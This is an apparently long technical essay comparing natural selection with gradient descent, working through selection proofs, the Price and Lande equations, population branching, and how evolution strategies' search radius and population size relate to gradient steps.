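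Two extensions relax the assumptions about population size and gene exchange. In a larger population, the argument still works if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. The chance of spreading to everyone then replaces the chance of winning. The other extension allows many mutations to circulate at once, provided that the population mixes its genes thoroughly through sex or another kind of exchange. The proof tracks the part of the genome that all members share, which changes over any period by the sum of the mutations that have spread to everyone. Mutations that raise fitness are more likely to spread, so the expected sum also points along the gradient. This holds only if the circulating mutations do not alter one another's effects on fitness and the population does not split into separate species. The next section covers the different mathematics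 needed for populations with lasting variation.

### The best of many variants

In both of these proofs, mutants are tried one at a time and the gradient comes from averaging. Kucharavy and colleagues instead generate N random perturbations of the current network, score each on the same minibatch, and move to the best. Their theorem covers a class of procedures that score each perturbed network separately and choose greedily. It excludes evolution strategies, which combine the scores of many variants into one move.

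By the theorem, as N grows, the best of N random points in a small ball gets closer to the best point in the ball, which is where the SGD step lands. The expected distance between the two moves therefore goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the surface is smooth and the gradient is not zero.

One step of their proof needs repair because it assumes that every variant with a lower loss is also closer to the SGD result. This is true if all the perturbations have the same length, but it can fail inside a ball, where a variant can lie slightly further downhill and also well off to one side. The conclusion still holds because, as N grows, some sample will almost certainly land close to the best point in the ball. The selected sample must be at least as far downhill as that one, so it must lie in a thin slice of the ball near the best point.

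This theorem is stronger than the other two in one respect, because it applies to a single step on a single minibatch, without averaging over runs or generations. But it requires two limits at once, and the radius must equal the length of the SGD step, η|g|. A procedure that doesn't know the gradient can't set that radius in advance. With a fixed radius, the best of many variants approaches the normalised step instead.

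The required number of variants is also enormous. Kucharavy and colleagues write that in any dimension above 100, coming within even 30 degrees of the gradient is unrealistic. Yet they trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits using only 20 perturbations per step, with settings copied from SGD. It passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, where guessing would give about 10%. They attribute this to the spread of SGD's updates. Updates from different minibatches of four images were most often about 80 degrees apart, so there are many acceptable directions, and a random perturbation only has to land near one of them.

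This experiment shows that selection can train a network, but it gives little information about the theorem. In 9,854 dimensions, the best of 20 random directions is typically about 89 degrees from the downhill direction of the loss used to rank them. Each step is therefore almost entirely sideways, and the network improves because the small downhill components add up over many steps while most of the sideways movement cancels out.

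Kucharavy and colleagues also compared the perturbations that lowered the loss with one another. The angles between these perturbations were statistically indistinguishable from the angles between random ones. They concluded that averaging successful perturbations is probably undesirable, but the evidence does not support this. If success depended only on the slope, two successful perturbations in 9,854 dimensions would on average be about 0.004 degrees closer together than two random ones, while the angles between random ones vary by about half a degree. A test on a moderate number of pairs would miss this difference, but the average of enough successful perturbations would still point down the slope.

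| Procedure | What follows the gradient | Length of the average step | Required limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, worse mutants sometimes kept (Whitelam and colleagues, finite β) | The average of many runs, while they stay close together | Proportional to the slope | Tiny mutations |
| One network, worse mutants never kept (Whitelam and colleagues, β = ∞) | The average, and each run over many trials | Fixed by σ | Tiny mutations |
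| Parent against mutant | The expected step | Depends on the selection rule | Infinitesimal mutations |
| Best of N on one minibatch (Kucharavy and colleagues) | Each single step | Set by the radius | Tiny radius and very large N |

### How much does "equivalent" claim?

The forum post presented its result as a proof that, under its assumptions, natural selection is mathematically equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. A critic replied that "equivalent" should mean the same in every respect, and that the two processes differ in several ways.

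Random mutation and minibatch SGD can differ in their noise, which in SGD can be correlated between parameters. Suppose that two parameters have slopes of 1 and 2 on one training example and −1 and −2 on another. The average slopes are zero, so the full gradient would not change either parameter. A minibatch of one example changes both in the same direction, and always changes the second twice as much as the first. Random mutation changes them independently, and since neither affects the average loss to first order, selection does not favor any combination of changes to that order.

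The post's defender answered that a more detailed model could produce such correlations. If the environment varies from one contest to the next, each mutant is tested on a random sample of conditions, much as a network is trained on a minibatch. This is right in principle, but the effect is small in the one-mutant procedures. If Whitelam's procedure measured the loss on one of these two examples at a time, with σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the example would shift the two parameters by 0.00005 and 0.0001 on average, while mutation would add independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each. In the best-of-N theorem, by contrast, with enough variants the winner on a minibatch approaches the SGD step on that minibatch, including its correlations.

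The critic also asked when the learning rate would be constant, as it is in plain gradient descent. The post had shown only that the step grows with the gradient in some way that depends on the selection rule. The defender replied that popular optimizers such as Adam also rescale their steps, and doubted that such details affect the conclusions people want to draw. The critic countered that engineers keep inventing optimizers because the differences matter. Adam trains networks faster than plain SGD, and the two reach solutions with different characteristics. For small mutations, the formula with p′(0)/p(0) shows that any smooth selection rule that favours the better variant gives a constant learning rate, while a hard cut-off does not.

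The critic also pointed out that curvature affects the outcome of real trials but has no effect on an SGD step, however large the step is. The equivalence holds for infinitesimal steps, but SGD is useful largely because it works with big ones. Curvature matters for small mutations too when the slopes are nearly flat. For example, if the two-parameter model is close to its minimum, at (0.002, 0.001), and is mutated with σ = 0.01, half of all mutations should lower the loss according to the slopes. Only about one in fifty does, because nearly all the others overshoot the bottom. A gradient step with η = 0.1 still lowers the loss there. In a large network the problem can begin further from the minimum, because a mutation changes every parameter at once and the effects of their curvatures add up.

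The most general objection was that the assumptions guarantee the result. If mutations have no preferred direction and are so small that only the slope matters, then only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step must lie along it. The critic argued that, by this standard, nearly every method that uses only losses or slopes is equivalent to gradient descent, even though these methods differ in many ways that people care about.

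This is a strong argument, but symmetry fixes only the line along which the average step lies. Selection in favour of better variants determines the direction along that line, and the details of the selection rule determine the step's length. A procedure that preferred worse variants would climb the loss surface along the same line, and one that chose at random would not move on average. The theorem still shows that blind variation, with no information about which changes would help, is enough for descent along the gradient once selection acts on the results.

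In a later review, the defender still endorsed the post and considered its discussion of the assumptions more valuable than the proof. The defender accepted that the post had said little about step size or the distribution of the noise, placed the models within a broad family of stochastic gradient methods, and agreed that calling them "SGD" without qualification could mislead. The review also listed what the models leave out of real evolution, including the formation of new species, learning within a lifetime and conflict between genes in the same genome. The defender expected specific evidence about trained networks to displace the evolutionary analogy quite easily when predicting how those networks will turn out.

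The word "equivalent" is therefore acceptable for the average direction of a small step on a fixed loss, when mutations have no preferred direction. For the strict rule with tiny mutations, it can also describe the path of a single run, provided the comparison is with normalised gradient descent and stops before the flat regions. Whitelam and colleagues go further and infer that the two methods converge in the same way and produce networks that perform equally well on new data. Both inferences hold only where the paths coincide, and nobody has shown that the paths coincide with the step sizes and minibatches that engineers use for large networks.

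These results all show that a procedure that builds and tests variants can move as gradient descent does, but it doesn't follow that gradient descent builds or tests anything. Similarly, the physicists' result doesn't imply that a real particle in a fluid tries out moves and rejects some of them.

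## What changes when a whole population is selected instead of one model?

The procedures in the previous section keep only one variant after each comparison. In a culture of bacteria, by contrast, many variants live side by side, and selection changes how common each one is. The population can improve without any individual changing, because its average shifts. If the variants are similar enough, that average moves in the way that gradient descent moves a model.

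### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published a general equation for the change in a population's average. Suppose that type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has the parameter value θᵢ. One generation later its descendants make up a fraction qᵢ′ and have an average value of θᵢ′. The population's average then changes by

Δθ̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) θᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (θᵢ′ − θᵢ).

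The left sum is the effect of selection, in which types keep their values but become more or less common. The right sum is the effect of transmission, in which descendants differ from their ancestors, for example through mutation.

Suppose half the members of a population have θ = 1 and half have θ = 3, so the average is 2. The members with θ = 1 produce three quarters of the next generation, and mutation raises every descendant's value by 0.1. Selection changes the average by 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.5 and transmission adds 0.1, so the new average is 1.6.

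The selection part has another form that looks more like a gradient step. A type's relative fitness is w = q′/q, which is 1.5 for the members with θ = 1 and 0.5 for the others. The selection part is the covariance of w and θ, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. This covariance equals the variance of θ, which is 1, times the slope of the line fitted to w against θ, which is −0.5, so the result is again −0.5.

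The Price equation does not depend on biology. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (Frank, 2017) applies it to a town's transport, where the average rating changes partly because people switch from cars to trains and partly because the trains get better or worse. The equation also cannot be false, because relative fitness is defined by the change in frequencies that actually occurred, so the equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average.

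### A narrow population climbs the gradient

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande gave the selection part a form with an actual gradient in it:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, which correspond to parameters, W̄ is the population's average fitness, and G is the matrix of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. The gradient ∇ln W̄ points in the direction the whole population would have to shift to raise ln W̄ fastest. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026), which derives optimizers from population genetics, calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

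For one trait with a Gaussian distribution, the derivation is short. Let the population have mean m and variance V. If m increases slightly, the density of members at the value θ changes at a relative rate of (θ − m)/V. The average fitness therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of fitness and θ, divided by V. Dividing by W̄ turns fitness into relative fitness, and multiplying by V gives

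Cov(w, θ) = V × (slope of ln W̄ with respect to m).

This holds for a Gaussian population of any width, provided that each member's fitness depends only on its own trait. Because W̄ is an average over all the members, the slope is that of a smoothed fitness surface, and it matches the slope at the population's centre only when V is small. If a model with loss L survives with weight exp(−L), its log fitness is −L, and the average of a narrow population moves by −V times the slope of the loss, which is a gradient step with the variance V as its learning rate.

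Suppose that L = x²/2 and the population is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance V. The slope of the loss at the mean is also 2. Multiplying the population's density by exp(−x²/2) gives another Gaussian, with mean 2/(1 + V) and variance V/(1 + V). The table compares one generation of selection, without mutation, with a gradient step from x = 2.

| Variance V | Mean after selection | Gradient step with η = V | Variance after selection |
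|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.980 | 1.980 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 1.818 | 1.800 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.182 | −18.000 | 0.909 |

At a variance of 0.01, selection and the gradient step agree to three decimal places. At a variance of 1, selection moves the mean to 1, while a step along the gradient at the centre would move it to 0. That step reaches the minimum only because the curvature is exactly 1. At a variance of 10, the gradient step goes far past the minimum, but selection still stops short of it because selection can only reweight members by their own losses. Lande's equation uses the smoothed slope, so it gives the correct mean in all four rows.

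The last column shows another difference, which is that selection reduces the variance that determines its speed. Starting from a variance of 0.01, 100 generations without mutation move the population's mean from 2 to 1, while 100 gradient steps at a constant rate of 0.01 move a single model from 2 to about 0.73. To keep the variance at 0.01, mutation has to add about 0.0001 per generation, which requires random changes with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

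### Frank's law

Frank's 2025 paper extends this way of dividing up change to learning in general. Its force-metric-bias law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f pushes towards better performance, and the metric M rescales it in each direction. The bias b contains systematic changes from other sources, such as momentum, and ξ is noise that averages zero.

Frank derives the first two terms from the Price equation. The selection part becomes Mf, where M is the covariance matrix of the parameters and f is the list of fitted slopes of fitness on each parameter. The transmission part becomes b. He then adds the noise to complete the law. The table shows how he interprets several procedures, with signs set for lowering a loss, so −g points downhill.

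| Procedure | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the population | Fitted slopes of fitness | Changes in transmission | Chance |
| Gradient descent | Learning rate | −g | None | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature matrix | −g | None | None |
| Minibatch SGD | Learning rate | −g | None | Sampling error |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Part of the learning rate | −g | Push from past gradients | None |
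| Adam | Learning rate divided by the typical recent size of each slope | −g | Rescaled push from past gradients | Sampling error |

Bayesian updating also fits this description. The hypotheses are the population, their probabilities are the frequencies, and each hypothesis's relative fitness is how well it predicts the data compared with the average. The selection example above is also a Bayesian calculation. If someone estimates a quantity as 2, with a variance of 0.01, and then measures it as 0, with a variance of 1, Bayes' rule moves the estimate to 1.980.

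Frank gets from populations to single models by arguing that an update depends only on the quantities in the formula. Two systems with the same metric, force and bias therefore have the same update, whether those quantities were calculated from a thousand members or at a single point. He also takes the limit in which all members have nearly the same parameters, where the fitted slopes become gradients.

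In that limit, however, the covariance matrix shrinks to zero, and so does the update. A single model needs a metric from another source, so Frank replaces the covariance with a measure of geometry that the algorithm's designer chooses. The formula stays the same, but M no longer comes from variation in the population.

### Grimmer's lineage simulations

Grimmer asks which optimizers could describe a lineage in a real evolving population, which takes more than a matching formula. He assumes that reproduction is asexual, that mutation is blind and adds a variance of μ² to every parameter in each generation, and that no member's fitness depends on the others.

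Under these assumptions, we can divide the population into groups in any way, let each group evolve separately, and then recombine them, weighting each by its average fitness. The result is exactly the population that would have evolved without the division.

Grimmer chooses narrow Gaussian groups. In each generation, a group's mean moves by its variance times the gradient of log fitness, and mutation widens the group by μ². Before long the group is too wide for the gradient at its centre to be a good guide. The analyst therefore divides it into narrower groups and follows one of them, picked at random. The narrower these groups are, the more their means are scattered, so the random pick shifts the mean that the analyst is tracking. This shift is genetic drift, the part of evolution that comes from chance. Its covariance matrix W is the variance that the analyst removed, which gives Grimmer's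 noise relation:

W = μ²I − (V_next − V).

V and V_next are the group's covariance matrices before and after the step, and I is the identity matrix, so mutation adds the same variance in every direction.

Suppose μ² = 0.0001 and the learning rate, which is the group's variance, stays at 0.01. Each step then needs noise with a variance of 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01. If the learning rate drops to 0.009 in one step, that step's noise variance rises to 0.0011. If the learning rate increases, the noise variance shrinks, and since it cannot be negative, the rate can rise by at most 0.0001 per step.

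Minibatch SGD satisfies the relation once an engineer adds this noise, with each minibatch corresponding to a new environment for one generation. A falling learning rate requires noise even without mutation, so common decaying schedules do not qualify without it. Grimmer's list also includes many approximations of Newton's method and of natural gradient descent, including Shampoo. Methods that adapt their metric often need a small delay as well, because the analyst has to fix the shape of the next group before chance determines its location. The metric therefore cannot depend on the gradient at that location.

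All of these methods also need the group to be narrow relative to the curvature of the surface, which limits the learning rate. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test surface with a narrow, curving ridge, Grimmer had to set the learning rate for plain gradient ascent to about 0.000003. With μ² = 0.0001, the noise overwhelmed the gradient and the lineage wandered at random.

Adam made progress along the ridge, but Grimmer's framework excludes its usual form because momentum keeps a model moving when the current gradient is zero. An evolving lineage with no differences in fitness can move only by drift. Grimmer therefore multiplies the momentum by a factor that measures how well the current gradient agrees with past ones.

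Suppose Adam doesn't rescale the slopes and gives momentum a weight of 0.9. If past steps pointed along x and the current downhill direction is along y, Adam moves mostly along x, in the proportions (0.9, 0.1), while the altered version moves by (0, 0.1). If the current downhill direction is the exact reverse of the past one, Adam still moves by 0.8 in the old direction, which is now uphill, while the altered version moves downhill by 1.

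Grimmer calls this change "minor", and the altered Adam follows the ridge about as well as the original with noise. But in that test the factor on the momentum, which is always 1 in ordinary Adam, averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 28, so the two versions must have scaled momentum very differently at many steps.

### Does a common formula show a common process?

Frank says that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis" because it describes a mathematical structure. His conclusion that designers of algorithms are mostly choosing among implementations of "the same underlying process" does not follow from that law. Any change in the parameters fits the formula if we assign all of it to b, even a change intended to make the model worse, so the formula cannot show that two updates come about in the same way.

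Grimmer makes a related complaint, that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative". It sorts the parts of an optimizer into four categories, but it does not identify an evolutionary mechanism that would produce them, or establish that one exists. Adam, for example, fits Frank's law as it is but fits Grimmer's framework only after alteration. Frank's classification is still useful because it shows, for instance, that a population's covariance matrix and Newton's inverse curvature matrix play the same role in an update.

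Grimmer's framework excludes some optimizers, so it is informative that an optimizer fits. But this shows only that the optimizer's path could be the path of a lineage in some population.

An analyst can choose how to divide the population into groups, and this freedom makes the relation between selection and gradient steps clearer. One extreme is to treat everyone as a single group, so that all selection happens within it. The other is to follow chains of single individuals from parent to child. Each chain is a pure random walk, because one individual contains no variation, and selection appears only in the weights used to recombine the chains. Between these extremes, each group takes noisy gradient steps. All three accounts describe the same population with the same history, so in this setting a gradient step is a group-level summary of selection among real members.

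The learning rate in a training run corresponds to the variance of a population, but the run has no individuals. Halving a population's variance requires removing individuals or making them more alike, whereas an engineer can halve the learning rate by changing a number. A single run also leaves out the final weighting by fitness, so even a run that satisfies Grimmer's relation reproduces one lineage, not the result of selection on the whole population.

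### Populations that split

The comparison with gradient descent assumes that a population's members are close to its average. Alfaro and Veruete (2018), in *Evolutionary branching via replicator-mutator equations*, study populations for which this stops being true. In their model, the density of members at each trait value grows if fitness there is above the population's average fitness and shrinks if it is below, while mutation spreads the density out like heat.

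One of their examples is the fitness function x² − x⁴, which has equal peaks at about −0.71 and 0.71 and a dip at 0. The population starts as a single symmetrical hump around 0. Members on either side of the dip reproduce faster than those in it, and if mutations are small enough, the hump splits into two. The Price equation correctly gives no change in the average, but the average no longer describes the population well, because members are now scarcer at 0 than on either side. Gradient ascent would stay at 0 if it started exactly there, and would otherwise end up at one of the peaks.

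Alfaro and Veruete prove that, for a broad class of fitness functions, the final distribution does not depend on where the population started. Gradient ascent on the same surface does depend on its starting point, so if it starts on the left, it ends at the left peak. When several peaks are equally high and mutations are small, the population eventually concentrates on the widest peaks, because mutations there reduce fitness less. However, the model assumes an infinite population, in which mutation immediately puts some members at every trait value. A finite population may never reach the other peak.

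The critic of the forum proof in the previous section expects this kind of splitting to be normal for neural networks, and mentions saddle points as a likely cause. In the critic's view, a population spread over even a tiny region of a network's loss surface would quickly break up into separate "tendrils", like dye in water, and come to resemble many gradient-descent runs instead of one.

A small calculation supports the claim about saddle points. The loss is ½(x² − y²), and the population starts centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 0.01 in each direction. Under selection with weight exp(−L) and no mutation, the variance in y reaches 0.02 after 50 generations, 0.1 after 90 and 1 after 99, by which time the variance in x has fallen to about 0.005. The average never moves, but the population stretches out in both directions along y. If the surface then leads down into different valleys on the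 two sides, the population divides. The calculation doesn't show how often this would happen on a real network's loss surface.

The proof's defender replied that the more detailed of the post's two models assumes that new species don't form, and considered the issue irrelevant to the analogy. It does matter for the comparison with gradient descent, because after a population splits, each group has its own average and climbs its own gradient. The groups also compete. If one settles at a loss of 0.1 and another at 0.2, the first grows relative to the second by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11, per generation, and by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 generations. Separate gradient-descent runs don't affect one another in this way unless somebody compares the finished models and keeps the best.

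Gradient descent and selection on a population can behave differently even where fitness is flat. Grimmer describes a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness, with death at the walls and higher fitness beyond the exit. Gradient descent doesn't move in a corridor because the gradient there is zero, but a large population spreads along the corridors by mutation, loses the members that hit the walls, and eventually has some descendants that get out.

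### Fitness that depends on the other members

So far, each variant has had a fixed fitness, but fitness can also depend on the rest of the population. A tree in a forest, for example, gets more light if it is taller than its neighbours. Suppose that a tree of height θ has fitness exp(θ − m), where m is the average height. Taller trees leave more offspring, and in a Gaussian population with variance V the average height rises by V in every generation. The average fitness doesn't rise with it, because it equals exp(V/2) whatever the value of m. ∇ln W̄ is therefore zero, and Lande's equation in the form above predicts no change in height. The Price equation still gives the correct change, because it uses the fitness differences between trees alive at the same time.

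Competition can also split a population after it has reached an apparent optimum. Biologists use a "canonical equation" to describe how the shared trait value of a nearly uniform population follows a fitness gradient. *Evolutionary branching in a stochastic population model with discrete mutational steps* (2012) derives such an equation for a population that climbs to an optimum at x = 0. The standard analysis, which treats mutations as vanishingly small, predicts that the population will divide exactly at x = 0. When mutations are small but have a fixed size, the model's population typically divides at some other value of x.

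*Adaptation in a stochastic multi-resources chemostat model* (2013) studies microbes that live on several nutrients in a vessel with a steady inflow. There too the canonical equation describes the approach but not the split, which happens near one of the equation's resting points and over a longer time. A population with a single varying trait can split there into two groups, but not into three or more at once. A gradient-descent run on a fixed loss has no equivalent of this split, and it stops when it reaches a minimum.

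### When members exchange genes

Grimmer's groups can evolve separately because asexual lineages never mix. Sexual reproduction mixes them by combining the genes of two parents. Suppose a model has the loss ½(x − y)², and half of a population is at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), so every member has a loss of zero. If offspring take x and y from randomly chosen parents, half of them will be at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with a loss of 2. Under the weight exp(−L), these offspring survive at about 14% of their parents' rate.

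The exchange leaves the averages of x and y at zero but removes the covariance between them. Before the exchange, selection for higher x would have raised y by the same amount, because every member had x = y. Afterwards, x can rise without y. Recombination has therefore changed G in Lande's equation, and with it the direction in which the population responds to a given gradient.

But gene exchange can also keep a population from splitting, which is why the forum proof's more detailed model assumed thorough mixing. Without gene exchange, a useful mutation stays in the lineage where it arose, and lineages with different useful mutations compete.

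## Do search radius and population size put selection and steering on one scale?

Selection and steering could be two ends of one scale. A procedure would be steering when it tests only variants very close to the current model, and would turn into selection as it tests more variants at greater distances. Two numbers would then determine where every training method falls on the scale. The search radius σ is the typical size of the change to each parameter, and the population size N is the number of variants the method builds in one step.

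*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" for what Demski calls selection, and claims that a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. Its central examples are gradient descent and A*, a route-finding algorithm, and its central counter-example is a thermostat. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski considers a related scale based on the resources needed to test an option. If testing takes too many resources to be feasible, the procedure has to produce a single good output without any trials, which is pure control. If testing takes almost none, the procedure can check every option and keep the best. Demski doubts that this scale covers every case, because a thermostat with perfect readings is still a controller, and he counts local search as selection even though it considers only small changes.

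The table places five methods by radius and number of variants.

| Method | Search radius | Variants built per step | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Vanishingly small (slopes at one point) | None besides the current model | Current model minus η times the gradient |
| One-mutant hill climbing | Small | 1 | The mutant, unless its loss is higher |
| Evolution strategy (ES) | Small to moderate | From 2 to about a million | Current model plus a score-weighted average of the perturbations |
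| Best-of-N perturbation | Small to moderate | Tens or more | The best variant |
| Global random search | The whole space | As many as the budget allows | The best variant found so far |

Radius and population size affect a method in different ways, so the order from top to bottom is not a single scale. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) splits the error of an ES update into sampling noise around the average update and a systematic gap between that average and the gradient chosen for comparison. Adding variants reduces the noise but not the gap, which depends on the radius.

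### What the radius changes

An evolution strategy draws N lists of d random numbers, each list written ε, from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. It builds the variants θ + σε, measures their losses, and moves the parameters by an average of the perturbations, weighted by score. On average, this lowers the blurred loss

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + σε)],

where E stands for the average over all draws of ε. The blurred loss is the average loss of a cloud of variants around the current model. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, describe the goal of ES in the same way, with reward in place of loss. The gradient of the blurred loss is

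∇L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + σε) ε]/σ.

Moving the centre of the cloud makes variants on one side more common and those on the other side rarer, so the change in average loss depends on how loss varies with position. The same reasoning led to Lande's equation. The formula uses measured losses, not slopes. For the loss ½x² at x = 2, with σ = 0.1, the perturbations ε = 1 and ε = −1 give variants at 2.1 and 1.9, with losses of 2.205 and 1.805. Multiplying each loss by its ε and averaging gives 0.2, and dividing by σ gives 2, which is the slope at x = 2.

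For a smooth loss and a small radius, the blurred loss is approximately

L + (σ²/2) × trace of the Hessian.

The Hessian is the matrix of curvatures, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along each parameter. The slopes cancel on average because every perturbation is as likely as its opposite. Curvature still contributes because, on a surface that curves upwards, both neighbours of a point lie higher than they would on a straight slope.

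Constant curvature, however, doesn't change the direction of the step. The earlier example, ½(x² + 4y²), has a trace of 5 everywhere, so blurring with σ = 0.1 raises the whole surface by 0.025 and doesn't change its slopes. The radius affects the average step only where the curvature varies.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-parameter test function, ½(xy − 1)², whose Hessian trace does vary. The loss is zero wherever xy = 1, including at (1, 1) and (4, 0.25). The trace is x² + y², which is 2 at the first point and about 16 at the second. Gradient descent stays at (4, 0.25) because both slopes are zero. With σ = 0.1, the blurred loss is about 0.080 there and 0.010 at (1, 1), so an evolution strategy moves along the valley towards equal values of x and y. It settles on average near (0.995, 0.995), where the true loss is slightly higher,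 at 0.00005, but the surroundings are flatter.

In a version with 200 parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient descent and random trials with a radius near zero left the trace almost unchanged, while random trials with a radius of 0.1 lowered it. Their proof that such methods reach the flattest minimum applies only to convex losses, which have a single valley, so it doesn't cover most neural networks.

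A finite radius therefore makes a gradient step sensitive to curvature, but methods that don't test variants can be sensitive to it too. Zhang and colleagues cite results that SGD also reduces the trace when the training labels contain random errors, and that large learning rates penalise the sharpest curvature. Sharpness-aware minimization, which takes the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy of the model, is designed to favour flat regions. A flat final network is therefore weak evidence that training compared real variants.

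A finite radius also helps where the loss is flat. If the loss is 1 when x is above zero and 0 otherwise, the slope at x = 0.05 is zero and gradient descent stops. With σ = 0.1, about 31% of variants fall below zero, and the blurred loss has a slope of about 3.5. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the blurred loss has a gradient even when the original loss jumps like this, as it does when the score is a count of correct answers.

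The more parameters a model has, the smaller σ must be before only the slopes matter. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) notes that a whole perturbation is usually much larger than σ. Its length is about σ√d, where d is the number of parameters, so with a billion parameters and σ = 0.001, each variant lies about 32 units from the current model. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of losses, the ES update becomes the ordinary gradient as d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The same σ can therefore be tiny for a small network and large for a big one, so σ alone cannot determine where a method belongs on a scale.

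### What more variants buy

The formula for the blurred gradient does not contain the population size, N. The method Zhang and colleagues study uses two variants per step, θ + σε and θ − σε, and moves along ε in proportion to the difference in their losses. Its average step is exactly a gradient step on the blurred loss. Using more variants brings each step closer to that average.

To see how much closer, suppose that σ is small enough for only the slopes to matter. Split each ε into a number u along the gradient and a remainder at right angles to it. A variant's loss then differs from the average loss in proportion to u, so ES weights each ε by u. Along the gradient, each trial contributes u², which averages 1 and is never negative, so bad trials help as much as good ones. The remainders have a length of about √d and point in random directions, so averaging N of them leaves a sideways part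 of length √(d/N). The cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction is therefore about

√(N/(N + d)).

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split, in which the part along the gradient stays constant as N grows and the sideways part shrinks. The same cosine follows from the formula for the average squared length of the estimated gradient in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023).

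Keeping only the best variant uses the trials less efficiently. The largest of 1,000 standard Gaussian numbers is typically about 3.2, and dividing it by √d gives the best trial's cosine.

| Parameters | Trials | Cosine of the best single trial | Cosine of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.005 | 0.7 |
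| 1 billion | 30 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 |

With a million parameters, the weighted average comes within 60 degrees of the downhill direction (a cosine of 0.5) after about 333,000 trials. The best single trial practically never comes that close, because each trial has less than a one in 10^62,000 chance of doing so, by the formula that Kucharavy and colleagues give for random directions.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the correlation between the ES estimate and the true minibatch gradient on a network with 3,274,634 parameters. The correlation averaged 3.9% with 10,000 variants and reached 20% with about 274,000. The formula predicts 5.5% and 28%. It gives almost exactly the measured values if the number of variants is halved, which would make sense if the variants came in mirrored pairs,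 since both members of a pair test the same line. For comparison, the gradients of two random minibatches had an average correlation of 39%.

A low cosine means that each step has to be short, because most of the movement is sideways and may raise the loss. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* shows that, without assumptions about how the curvature is distributed, the largest safe learning rate is N/(d + N − 1) times that of SGD. With a million parameters, a method that tests one direction per step then needs about a million steps to match the progress of one gradient step, while a method that tests 1,000 directions needs about 1,000 steps. Both use about a million trials in total, and the total rises noticeably only when N approaches d. In this worst case, the population size mainly determines how many trials the method runs before each update.

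In practice the slowdown can be much smaller, because sideways movement does little harm where the loss surface is nearly flat. A useful measure is the effective rank of the Hessian, which is its trace divided by the sharpest curvature. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* proves that if this rank stays low near the current model, the slowdown depends on the rank and not on d. It offers this as the reason random trials can fine-tune networks with billions of parameters, although measuring the rank directly in such a network would take too much computation. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes a similar point with a linear model that receives every input twice, which doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder.

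### Two meanings of population size

Gradient descent has a population of one if we count the models that exist, but an infinite population if we count the directions compared in a step, because the slopes rank every direction at once. The best-of-N theorem supports the second count, because in its limit an SGD step looks like selection from an unlimited number of variants.

The two counts put gradient descent at opposite ends of the population axis. The first groups it with the thermostat, so *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* can make it a central example of search only by using the second. But the second count is too broad. A heat-seeking missile, Demski's standard example of control, also has an infinite population by this count, because its sensor gives the direction of the heat, which is enough information to rank every possible turn.

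Counting the built models has a different drawback. The count is a real property of a program, but it can change enormously without affecting where the model goes. A program that finds the slopes by changing one parameter at a time builds a variant for every parameter, while backpropagation builds none. Both take the network along the same path, apart from small numerical errors.

A larger population can also make a method more like steering, the opposite of what the scale predicts. As an evolution strategy uses more variants, each step comes closer to a gradient step on the blurred loss and, if the search radius is small, to an ordinary gradient step.

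### Combining the scores

In the forum discussion *optimisation selective versus predictive*, the reader who described gradient descent as selecting among local steps also remarked that the practical differences between methods lie in how they propose changes and how they promote some of them. Two methods can have the same radius and number of variants and still differ in both respects.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and its loss is ½|θ|², half its squared distance from the best model. The current model is at distance 10, so its loss is 50. With σ = 0.001, each variant lies about 1 unit away from the current model and has a loss of about 50.5. The variants' losses differ by only about 0.01, so in 1,000 trials none comes close to beating the current model, and a hill climber would reject them all.

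An evolution strategy can use the same 1,000 losses. In so many dimensions, all perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature raises every loss by almost the same amount, about 0.5. Subtracting the average score cancels this shared increase, and the remaining differences come almost entirely from the slope. The weighted average of the perturbations has a cosine of about 0.03, and a step of length 0.3 in that direction lowers the loss by about 0.05. Dailey and colleagues report this pattern in real training runs, where models kept improving although nearly every variant was worse than its parent.

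The best variant is worse than the current model, but its direction is still useful. Moving a short way toward it would lower the loss by about 0.0005, roughly a hundredth of the reduction from the weighted average. Moving all the way to it, as plain best-of-N does, would raise the loss. So the same 1,000 measurements can lead to no movement, a small improvement, a much larger one or a worse model, depending on the rule.

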